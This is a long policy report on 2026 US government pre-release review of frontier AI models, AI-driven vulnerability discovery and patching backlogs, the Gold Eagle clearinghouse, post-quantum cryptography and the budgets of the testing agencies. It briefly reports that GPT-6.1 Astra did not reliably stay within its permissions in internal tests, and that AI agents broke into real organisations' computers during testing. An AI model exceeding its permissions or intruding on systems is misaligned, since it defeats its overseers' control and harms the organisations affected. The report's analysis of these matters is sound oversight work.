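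It may be a coincidence that twenty-seven days is close to the length of the American window. OpenAI's own tests had prompted the warning, its safety framework requires stronger protections for a model at the Critical level, and it had been strengthening those protections during August. OpenAI might have taken just as long, and held back the same functions, even if no official had asked to see the model.

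Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes how OpenAI dropped the planned October release of the next version of its model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. This was the biggest known change to any launch in 2026, and it came from the developer's own testing. OpenAI later released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

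Unlike a government team, a developer can test a model throughout training, draw on what its staff have seen the model do in daily work, and cancel the product without needing legal power to do so. Cancelling also loses the developer money, so a public decision to cancel is fairly convincing evidence that the test results worried it. But a company can't prove in the same way that it would stop the next time, with a rival about to launch. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI cited their companies' voluntary pauses while calling for tighter rules.

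### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and gave it first to members of its Fairwind Program. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes them as a trusted group of cloud customers, government agencies and security partners. Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds Gemini 4 Argon To AI Mode* reports that Google promised a wider release "as soon as possible". Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* says Google would first finish testing with US agencies and a small pool of partners.

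Thirteen days later, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the wider release to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Ordinary users still needed a paid subscription. Google hasn't described any changes it made because of the agencies' findings.

The executive order places the government's 30 days before a model's release to other trusted partners, and Argon's release doesn't obviously follow that sequence. On the day the Fairwind members got Argon, Digital Trends reported that Google was still working with the US government to give officials access. Officials may have seen an earlier version under CAISI's May agreement with Google DeepMind. If they hadn't, they were examining the model at the same time as the partners, when they were supposed to go first.

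### The dates together

In this table, "unknown" means that the date or request is not public.

| Model | Government access before launch | What officials asked for | What changed | Wider release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | In the weeks before 9 June; exact date unknown | No access for foreign nationals, by order of 12 June | Off the market for 19 days; new classifier; promises on future models | 9 June, restored 1 July |
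| Claude Mythos 5 | Unknown | The same order | Some US organisations regained access from 26 June | None; trusted partners only |
| GPT-5.6 | Before 26 June; exact date unknown | A limited first release | Small group of US partners for 13 days | 9 July |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK testing before release; date of US access unknown | Unknown | Strongest cyber functions kept for selected testers | From 3 September |
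| Gemini 4 Argon | Unknown | Unknown | Selected users only for 13 days | 13 October, for paying users |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI cancelled the release after its own tests | None |

None of the delays lasted 30 days. But these intervals run from an announcement, a warning or an order to the wider release, so they don't measure how long officials spent testing. With a 13-day delay, officials could have had access to the model for two months or for a few hours before the public received it.

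### Who gets a model first

Before June, developers chose their own early users. Anthropic picked the members of Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. On 17 July, CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter in reporting that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use the companies' newest models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relays the report and says that both partner lists needed government approval through a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House said participation was voluntary.

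Government approval goes further than the executive order, which lets developers choose trusted partners with the government but gives officials no veto. The Mythos 5 case supports the account of CNBC's sources, at least for June, because Lutnick wrote that he had personally determined the safeguards were good enough for certain partners. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that more than 100 American institutions regained access to the model under that decision.

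Involving officials in this choice can help because they may know things the developer does not. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign service has broken into a company that wants early access. CISA knows which small suppliers many hospitals or water plants depend on, while a developer is more likely to think of its biggest customers.

When the government chooses who gets a model first, it also leaves some companies out. GPT-5.6's first release excluded foreign companies, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for Glasswing's international partners when the export controls ended. A German maker of software that American factories use would have had to wait, even though a flaw in its code endangers those factories as much as a flaw in American software does.

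Choosing early users also lets an administration hand out favours. Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, gives an example in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Without public rules, officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, refuse the Democratic National Committee, and never disclose either decision. He doesn't claim this has happened, but outsiders would have no way of finding out if it had.

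### Whether the voluntary system is really licensing

The Trump administration delayed two model releases within four weeks of issuing Executive Order 14409. The order's section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser, cited that wording when the order came out, and said that shortening the review from 90 days to 30 would let companies take part without delaying their releases.

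Conner argues that a series of events together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step creates one. The government recalled Anthropic's models, OpenAI then agreed to restrict GPT-5.6 and waited for approval, and in August the administration finished a framework that it kept secret. The steps add up to licensing, he writes, because the recall was an implicit threat to every later developer. He repeated the argument in October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), published by Lawfare, where he also asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. That would matter a good deal to the British testers.

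People with different politics reached the same conclusion. Dean Ball, a former Trump White House official, had predicted it when the president signed the order. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, which the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation also published on 26 June, he writes that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Mowshowitz calls the arrangement an "ad hoc licensing regime". Ball disclosed that he was about to join OpenAI, which gave him a stake in the matter, but he also says the government's security concerns are legitimate.

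Officials cleared Fable 5 on 30 June and GPT-5.6 on 8 July, weeks before the framework was finished. Days before the first clearance, Ball had expected them to refuse every request for a general release until they had a safety standard. Officials were evidently willing to decide without a finished standard, which is better for companies than a permanent refusal but gives the next applicant little guidance.

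*Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) relays a late-June Politico interview with Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology. Khan said officials had ended up with an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models because they had dismissed the risks, done no preparation and hired none of the experts they needed. The speed of events supports him. The government recalled Fable ten days after the order and seven weeks before the framework was due, and didn't explain the problem in its letter.

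The restrictions fell on the most capable models, as the order had intended. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper and faster model about as capable as Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were still held up. Khan also said that the administration had caused an almost complete moratorium on new releases, but that was an exaggeration, or at least it didn't last.

The word "licence" was literally accurate for part of June, when Anthropic needed special licences to export the two models. According to Outlook Business, Lutnick's letter lifting the controls said that Anthropic no longer needed them. The requirement came from export law, which the order did not change, so the administration could demand a licence while denying that the order created one. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

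GPT-5.6 is a harder case. OpenAI received a request, and it would have broken no known rule by launching anyway. The consequences it expected matter more than the legal position, and it had just seen a competitor lose its two best models overnight. An industry adviser told Politico that companies seemed to be "walking on eggshells" and were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it imposed export controls on them. No developer has publicly refused such a request, so nobody knows what the penalty would be.

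Anthropic had let the government test Fable's safeguards before launch, and there is no public sign that officials had asked it to delay, so Conner goes too far when he says that the administration was punishing companies for not complying with its requests. The Pentagon dispute began with a refusal, but it concerned a different contract. Anthropic's experience is arguably more worrying for other developers than punishment for noncompliance, which they could avoid by cooperating.

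The critics' case is stronger for June and July, when two companies couldn't sell their best models widely until officials agreed, regardless of the order's wording. There is less evidence for their view from August on. Google spoke of testing with agencies before Argon's wider release but didn't say that it needed their permission, and officials may have had no objection to either Argon or Astra. Because the framework is secret, it is hard to tell whether a company was free to launch or had already obtained consent.

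Several critics of the current system want the government to have more formal power. Anthropic says officials should be able to block unsafe models under a law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Conner would give the executive temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. OpenAI said only that the GPT-5.6 process shouldn't become the long-term default. A statute like the one Conner describes would let a developer appeal a refusal, whereas in June Anthropic could only negotiate, or sue while its models stayed offline.

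### What the cases can and can't show

The effect of government involvement on a release is easiest to judge for GPT-5.6, because Altman said publicly that OpenAI had planned an open launch and dropped it at the government's request. For 13 days, the request changed who could use the model. The effect was larger for Fable 5, but the government was reacting to a discovery made after launch, when any pre-release window would already have closed.

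Such a comparison isn't possible for Astra and Argon. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in April, two months before the order, because it considered the model dangerous, and OpenAI and Google might have staged their launches for the same reason. Google may also have started with a small group for commercial reasons, since serving a new model to everyone at once takes a great deal of computing power.

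It is much harder to tell whether the reviews prevented harm. If no hospital suffered an attack involving GPT-5.6 in July, the delay may have given defenders time to repair their systems, OpenAI's safeguards may have been enough, or no criminal may have tried. To separate these explanations, researchers would want similar models released without review, but there aren't any. Officials review the most capable models, so comparing those with unreviewed ones would mostly measure the difference in capability.

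Published test results would show what officials had found and whether the developer fixed it before launch. But the Center for AI Safety reports that, days after Trump signed the order, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. If so, the instruction had exceptions, since CAISI and its British counterpart published their assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. For American models, the public mostly has to rely on developers' accounts, such as Anthropic's report of what CAISI thought of the company's classifiers.

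The known cases are also unrepresentative. Most of the evaluations that CAISI had completed by May 2026 never made the news. The public heard about Fable 5 because millions of people lost access to it, and about GPT-5.6 because Altman complained. A review in which officials found a serious flaw and the developer fixed it before launch would be the best argument for a testing window, but confidentiality terms are most likely to hide that kind of case.

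## Using the model to repair government systems before release

A model that can break into a network can also find the weaknesses an attacker would use, so a government with early access could repair its own systems before the model is released. The search takes hours or days, but people then have to check each finding, tell whoever owns the software, write a fix and install it on every affected machine. By November 2026, software owners had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the best-documented example of such work.

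### Following one flaw

By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had found a flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source cryptography library that runs on billions of devices. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model wrote an exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates, the digital documents that prove a website's identity, and so make a fake bank site look genuine. wolfSSL's developers have since fixed the flaw. Suppose a government agency had instead found it during a testing window, while scanning the software in its network routers.

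The agency would first have had to choose the routers, which requires knowing what software they contain. A library like wolfSSL can be part of a product sold under another company's name and not appear in any purchasing record. The agency also needs code to scan. wolfSSL's code is public, but the router's maker may keep the rest of its software secret, and the agency might need permission to examine it.

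Models have sped up the search for flaws more than any other step. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla later found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version.

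Someone then has to check whether each finding is real, since it may be a false alarm, a harmless bug, a flaw already reported, or a real flaw in code that no attacker can reach. Garrity (2026) recalls in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that three of the five findings Mythos reported in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were false positives, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a vulnerability.

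If the wolfSSL flaw passes this check, the agency tells the library's developers privately and waits. OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules for this step. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), an engineer reviews each automated finding before OpenAI sends it, and OpenAI usually publishes only with the owner's consent. Anthropic sets a deadline of 90 days for flaws it reports in 2026. From 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the deadline to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, with a possible 14-day extension. If a government agency followed the new rules and reported a serious flaw on day 10 of its 30-day window, the owner would have until day 40, or day 54 with the extension.

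A model can also draft the patch. Many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview for this, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Someone who knows the program still has to check that the patch fixes the flaw without breaking something else. Anthropic reports that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. That figure probably leaves out the slowest cases, because it was taken in May, when owners hadn't fixed most of the flaws.

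When wolfSSL's developers publish their patch, the agency's routers are still vulnerable. The router's maker has to build the new version into its own software, test it and send it out. The agency then tries the update on a spare router and waits for a night when it can take the network down. A hospital or an air traffic control centre may have few such nights, and some old equipment will never get an update because its maker has stopped supporting it.

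Publishing a patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. The security researcher Himanshu Anand claims AI can turn this comparison into a working exploit in 30 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (2026). If he is even roughly right, an agency that takes three weeks to install an update is in more danger during those weeks than before the patch came out.

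| Step | What the model speeds up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the system | Searching software inventories | Incomplete inventories; permission to examine suppliers' code |
| Search for flaws | Almost all of the work | Setting up secure access to sensitive code |
| Check the findings | Reproducing a flaw; a first estimate of its severity | Expert review |
| Tell the owner | Drafting the report | Waiting for a reply |
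| Write and test a patch | A first draft and some tests | The owner's review; checks against other software |
| Install it everywhere | Little | Suppliers' updates; maintenance schedules; old hardware |

Federal agencies have deadlines for the last step. Directives that CISA issued in 2019 and 2021 gave civilian agencies 15 days to fix a critical flaw on an internet-facing system and 30 days for a high-severity one, counting from when CISA's scans detected it. For recent flaws that attackers were already exploiting, the usual limit was two weeks. The security ratings company Bitsight found in 2024 that organisations fixed most of these exploited flaws after CISA's deadline, though federal agencies met it more often than others. These deadlines apply only to flaws that CISA already knows about, so they don't cover a zero-day that a model has just found. Agencies also can't install a patch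 until the supplier has written it.

### What Glasswing and Daybreak have found

Within about a month, Glasswing's roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 critical or high-severity flaws in their own software. Anthropic was also scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it tracks those findings on a public dashboard. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97. By 2 November, according to Anthropic (2026), it had reported 5,087 flaws, and owners had patched 629.

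The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, from 6 to 12 percent, but the number without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported around 21 flaws a day and owners patched around three. The true number of patches is probably somewhat higher, because developers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

Most of the findings hadn't reached anyone who could fix them. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009 of them, or 94.2 percent, but only 1,862 of the reviewed flaws had been reported to the owners. Anthropic says that it and its partners lack the capacity to report everything they have confirmed. It had sent owners another 3,225 findings without an independent check. Some owners prefer to receive findings this way, but others have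 asked the company to slow down because they need more time to design patches.

The 94.2 percent is also generous. It includes real flaws that someone had already reported or that the owner is unlikely to fix, for example because they affect code that isn't normally reachable. In September, Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, compared Anthropic's dashboard with its detailed ledger and found 421 patched flaws on the dashboard but 202 in the ledger. Of the flaws that both Claude and a program's developers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent critical or high, while the developers rated only 51.3 percent that way. An agency that repaired flaws in the order Claude ranked them would spend much of its month on less serious problems.

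Garrity still considers such tools very useful for finding flaws. The security writer Bruce Schneier is harsher. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he called the project a fantastic PR move and complained that Anthropic wouldn't release details while almost none of the flaws had patches. Details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers, so Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them. It publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it reports or plans to report, so outsiders can later check that it didn't change the details. But these fingerprints don't show whether a finding was important.

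Companies that repair their own code have done much better than the volunteers who maintain open-source projects. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests fixes, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. These customers did not have to wait for an outside owner to act. A government agency would presumably also make the most progress within 30 days on software that its own staff wrote and maintain.

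OpenAI's Daybreak programme began in May 2026 and soon faced the same shortage of people. In June the company started Patch the Planet with the security firm Trail of Bits. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) says security engineers review the findings first, to reduce the burden on maintainers. ITPro's *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program* reports that more than 30 projects signed up, including curl and the programming language Python.

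Anthropic supplied Mythos Preview to the US government in the spring, but the most detailed public accounts of officials using such models to repair software come from Europe. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and CERT-EU, which protects EU institutions, used several companies' models to review 27 software projects. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 of the potential flaws reported and confirmed 95 percent of those. Their confirmation is better evidence than a check by a firm hired by the model's developer, although the maintainers may have assessed the most convincing reports first.

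ENISA also used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions run. CERT Polska, a Polish cybersecurity team, found six in the operating system of MikroTik's routers. Its researchers tested them on real devices and reported them to MikroTik. After the company released fixes, the team confirmed that the fixes stopped the attacks it had observed. These numbers are much smaller than Glasswing's, but all ten flaws now have published fixes. OpenAI says that British officials work with it on cyber testing and evaluation, which is different from repair.

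### A hypothetical scan of 1,000 flaws

In a hypothetical case, an agency gets a model on day 0, and by day 5 a scan has produced 1,000 candidate flaws. From day 5, staff check 20 a day, and 60 percent turn out to be real. Each real flaw then takes 25 days to patch, including installation.

The staff confirm 12 real flaws on day 5 and close them on day 30. They close no others within the window. Checking all 1,000 candidates takes 50 days, so the staff confirm the last flaws on day 54 and close them on day 79, bringing the total closed to 600. The table shows what happens if the agency improves part of the process.

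| Change | Closed by day 30 | All 600 closed by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | Day 79 |
| The scan takes no time at all | 72 | Day 74 |
| Staff check 40 a day | 24 | Day 54 |
| Patching and installation take 12 days | 168 | Day 66 |
| Staff check 40 a day and repairs take 12 days | 336 | Day 41 |

Faster repair does the most to increase the number of flaws closed by day 30, while adding checkers does the most to finish the work sooner. A faster model helps little with either. Even with twice the staff and half the repair time, 264 known flaws are still open when the window ends.

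Twenty checks a day is optimistic for one agency. The six outside firms that Anthropic hired reviewed 6,376 findings in the year to 2 November, or about 17 a day between them. If they did all of that work after Glasswing's launch on 7 April, they reviewed about 31 a day. Either way, the example has one agency checking flaws at a rate comparable to that of six specialist firms combined.

The assumption that 60 percent are real looks pessimistic. At Glasswing's rate of 94.2 percent, the same staff would confirm almost 19 flaws on the first day instead of 12, and the agency would have 942 to repair instead of 600. By day 30 it would have closed about 19 of them, or 2 percent, the same share as before.

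The example also assumes that the agency can repair any number of flaws at once. Under that assumption, if every patch took Glasswing's average of two weeks, developers would have finished about 226 patches by day 30, but the agency would still have to install them. Glasswing's record suggests that developers can't fix so many flaws at once, because they had patched only 12 percent of the reported flaws after several months.

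Until a patch is ready, an agency can protect itself by taking a vulnerable server off the internet, turning off the faulty function, or watching closely for signs that someone is using the flaw. Some of these measures take an afternoon. In a month, an agency could do more good by protecting 200 systems temporarily than by repairing 12 flaws permanently, provided it makes the remaining repairs later.

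### The clearinghouse

If ten agencies and banks scan the same open-source library, its two volunteer maintainers may get ten reports of the same flaw. In March 2026, HackerOne paused a programme that paid researchers for finding flaws in open-source software, because flaws were being found faster than maintainers could fix them. Executive Order 14409 calls for a clearinghouse for AI-discovered flaws to reduce duplicated effort. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) reports that the order gave the Treasury 30 days to form it, in consultation with the directors of the NSA and CISA and other officials.

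The White House launched the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon run it together (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). A senior official said it would stop participants from scanning for the same flaws, confirm which flaws were real, and have engineers from industry and government decide what to fix first and help fix it. The White House wouldn't name the participating companies.

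CISA introduced the Gold Eagle reporting software in August. As ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* explains, it takes in reports, checks them and removes duplicates. Reports that meet CISA's standards then open a case in VINCE, the platform CISA already used to connect people who find flaws with the owners of the affected software. Gold Eagle therefore mainly speeds up checking and notification, but it can't compel a supplier to write a patch or an agency to install one.

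Taking part is voluntary. Senator Mark Warner told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in June that a purely voluntary system would put the banking system and national security at risk. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* lists liability and confidentiality among the questions for a company considering whether to join. A bank that reports a flaw in its own systems admits in writing that it knew about the flaw, which could hurt it in court if the repair is late.

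In August, experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government's promises were overblown but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. That help would be valuable in the hypothetical scan, where the agency closes only 12 flaws in the window and the benefit depends on which 12 it chooses. Gold Eagle's own security also matters, because a central collection of unpatched flaws is an attractive target for foreign spies.

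### When an agency would rather keep the flaw

The Pentagon helps manage Gold Eagle and includes the NSA, which protects sensitive government networks and breaks into foreign ones. If a new model finds a flaw in a router that US agencies and a foreign army both use, reporting the flaw protects the agencies but closes off a way for the NSA to break into the army's network.

The NSA faced this choice with a flaw in Microsoft Windows, which it reportedly exploited for about five years using a tool called EternalBlue. It warned Microsoft in early 2017, after learning that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later. On 12 May, attackers used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware around the world. WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts in England, even though the patch had been available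 for 59 days.

The United States decides such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under a charter the White House published in November 2017, an agency that finds a flaw unknown to the public and the software's maker submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which then have five to say whether they agree with the proposed decision. If they don't, their experts have seven more to seek a compromise. Any remaining disputes go to a board with members from defence, intelligence and civilian departments. If the government decides to disclose the flaw, it aims to tell the owner within seven business days.

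These steps can take up to 20 business days, or four weeks, not counting any time the board spends on a dispute. A contested flaw could use up the whole testing window before its owner hears about it. The charter exempts flaws found through security research or incident response if the finder intends to disclose them quickly. A defensive scan could use that exemption, but an agency that wants to keep a flaw secret has no reason to call its scan defensive.

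The board weighs how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, whether others are likely to find the flaw, and how valuable it is for intelligence or law enforcement. Once a year, it reviews each flaw it has kept secret. Several of its members have no spying role, which is some protection against the NSA's interest. But the process wasn't built for the output of AI models. The government disclosed 39 flaws through it in fiscal year 2023, including ten it had previously decided to keep, and Anthropic now reports about 39 every two days.

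Britain has a similar arrangement. GCHQ, its signals-intelligence agency, decides which flaws to keep secret and also includes the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises the public on cyber defence.

The case for keeping a flaw secret depends on nobody else finding it. Others will probably find a flaw that turns up during a testing window, because everyone who gets the model after release can run the same search. Researchers already often find the same flaws independently. Anand writes of ten unrelated people finding the same bug within six weeks, and Garrity counted 18 flaws that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them. An intelligence agency might still want to use such a flaw during the few weeks before release, when it is most useful for spying and disclosing it would help defenders most.

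The executive order doesn't say who owns a finding that officials make during the window. A developer could ask in its access agreement that officials report any flaw they find using its model. The agreements are secret, so the public can't tell whether any developer has done so.

### A repair that takes years

At the end of 2026, AI companies told the US government about discoveries affecting cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. Much of today's encryption depends on problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time but that a large quantum computer could. No such machine exists yet, but NIST has published standards for "post-quantum" cryptography to prepare for one. Some of these standards rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

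On 30 November, Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical way for a quantum computer to attack the mathematics behind two of the new standards. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the company had first shared the work with outside cryptographers and the government. Anthropic said the result had no practical consequences for today's security systems but lowered its long-term confidence in this kind of lattice. Experts said the attack falls far short of breaking either standard, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

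Two days later, the NSA told the owners and suppliers of the most sensitive government systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. It said that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, and that these discoveries, together with quantum computing, were a significant threat. On the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director said in a calmer joint statement that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

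The two statements are compatible. The NSA was writing for people who run military and intelligence networks, where secrets must last for decades. An enemy can copy encrypted messages now and read them once the technology exists, so a cable that must stay secret until 2045 may already be at risk. The joint statement addressed everyone else, including online shoppers, who have much less reason to worry.

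The seriousness of the discoveries is harder to judge. The NSA didn't name the companies, and it may have meant something other than Anthropic's published result. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and five other companies backed the call for upgrades in a joint statement. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." Outsiders can't check what officials told Prince, though they can check Anthropic's mathematics. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption, although they too want organisations to upgrade quickly.

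The repair will take years in any case. An agency has to find every place where its systems use the old methods, including in the chips that check a device's software when it starts. Some of those chips can't be updated, so the agency has to buy new hardware. The NSA suggests using longer keys with established methods as a stopgap. It also wants owners to isolate and monitor systems they can't fix at once, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

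The government had begun this work before the announcements. An executive order of June 2026 requires the most important federal systems to change how they exchange encryption keys by 2030 and how they sign data by 2031. Agencies have until 2035 to finish the rest. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026) explains to agencies how to carry out the order. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has also told organisations with critical systems and valuable data to move to post-quantum cryptography, according to 444's *Napi AI-para* (2026).

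Even the earliest of these deadlines is more than three years away, and no government could keep a model off the market for that long while it replaced its hardware. If a model made such a discovery during a testing window, officials could use the 30 days to confirm it, warn the owners of the most sensitive systems and control who learned the details. A further difficulty is that Anthropic's result concerns the standards agencies are moving to. The NSA left those standards unchanged, but it wants new systems to be able to switch methods so that the next discovery doesn't require new hardware again.

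### The months before open-weight models catch up

The UK AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months for open-weight models, so defenders have much longer than 30 days before everyone has a model as good as the one under test. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards against misuse.

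The agency in the hypothetical scan would close all 600 flaws by day 79. If the window ended on the day of public release and an open-weight equivalent followed four months later, the agency would have about 150 days in total and could finish more than two months early. It could also do work that takes longer than a month. Microsoft releases most of its security patches monthly, so a 30-day window usually includes one regular batch, while seven months include about seven.

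Glasswing's results are less encouraging. By 2 November the project had been running for 209 days, and owners had patched only 12 percent of the reported flaws. Some of those reports were only days old, and many of the owners were volunteers. But the extra months don't guarantee a repair, and they are still far too few for repairing cryptography.

The institute's estimate comes from only two open-weight models, and the next one could arrive sooner than estimated. An older model that doesn't match the best closed one in every respect is also enough to attack hospitals if it can exploit one common software flaw they haven't fixed.

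Defenders benefit from the lag only if they can use the closed model during it, so the choice of trusted partners matters. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services. Glasswing had grown to about 200 organisations by June, but Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

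## Whether the testing agencies have the staff, access and secure facilities

American companies build most of the strongest AI models, but Britain's testing body, UK AISI, has several times the budget of its US counterpart, CAISI. UK AISI receives £66 million a year. CAISI had about $15 million in fiscal 2026, from a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. This budget limits how many models CAISI's staff can examine at once. Money also affects how safely models can be tested, because containing them takes people and equipment. During tests in 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' computers.

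### Budgets and staff

| Body | Annual budget | Staff | Reported testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | About $15 million, including the loan | Less than a third of UK AISI's | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| UK AISI | £66 million | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams | More than 30 of the most advanced models |
| CISA | About $2.6 billion | About 2,400 at the end of 2025 | Mainly defends networks |

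The British budget and staff figures come from the UK AI Security Institute, and the number of models comes from DSIT, its parent department. The two testing counts aren't comparable, because one model can go through several evaluations.

Comparisons of CAISI's and UK AISI's budgets differ mainly in whether they include CAISI's loan. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) counts only the appropriation and puts UK AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* includes the loan and says UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding.

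The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that a technical employee costs CAISI about $350,000 a year in total. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people if CAISI bought nothing else. The institute thinks a minimal CAISI needs $26 million a year, and one that could do everything in the administration's AI Action Plan needs $84 million. The president's fiscal 2027 budget request includes $27 million for CAISI. Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget* (2026) reports that the same request would cut NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The administration prepared the request before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

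Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law would provide $20 million a year. At a hearing in July, he said CAISI really needed closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that CAISI needed more resources. He said people who can test these models can easily earn more in the private sector, and suggested recruiting them for limited tours of duty.

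Federal hiring typically takes months, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) points out, so an agency can't hire more staff after a 30-day window opens. The paper argues that pay ceilings probably make it impossible to employ hundreds of specialists permanently, and recommends ways to bring in outside experts during a crisis. Those experts would need security clearances in advance to help with classified tests.

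CAISI has had trouble keeping its leaders. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three more senior officials would move to the White House. Critics told the Associated Press that such close ties to the White House could let politics shape the centre's findings, while others thought they might bring it more influence and money.

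CAISI has lacked influence even though people in Washington widely regard its technical team as one of the strongest in government. Transformer reports that CAISI appears to have tested Claude Fable 5 a few days before the government forced the model off the market, but that the results had little effect on the decision.

CISA is much larger but lost about a third of its staff in 2025. According to the Institute for Progress, it still had no access to Mythos Preview weeks after Anthropic first supplied the model to others. The president's request would also cut CISA's budget, but Senate appropriators want to raise it by $77 million, to about $2.68 billion in fiscal 2027, MeriTalk reports. Their proposal includes more than $60 million for hiring into critical positions and at least $5 million for AI-enabled attack testing and automated security checks. The money would help agencies find and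 repair their own weaknesses but wouldn't give CAISI or the NSA more people to test models. The NSA doesn't publish its budget or say how many of its staff test AI.

### Six models at once

American developers launched at least six major models in September 2026. Claude Mythos 5.1 came out on the 1st, GPT-6 Astra on the 3rd, and Gemini 4 Argon on the 30th. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna came out on the 22nd, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. If each had gone through a 30-day testing window just before launch, all six windows would have been open on 31 August.

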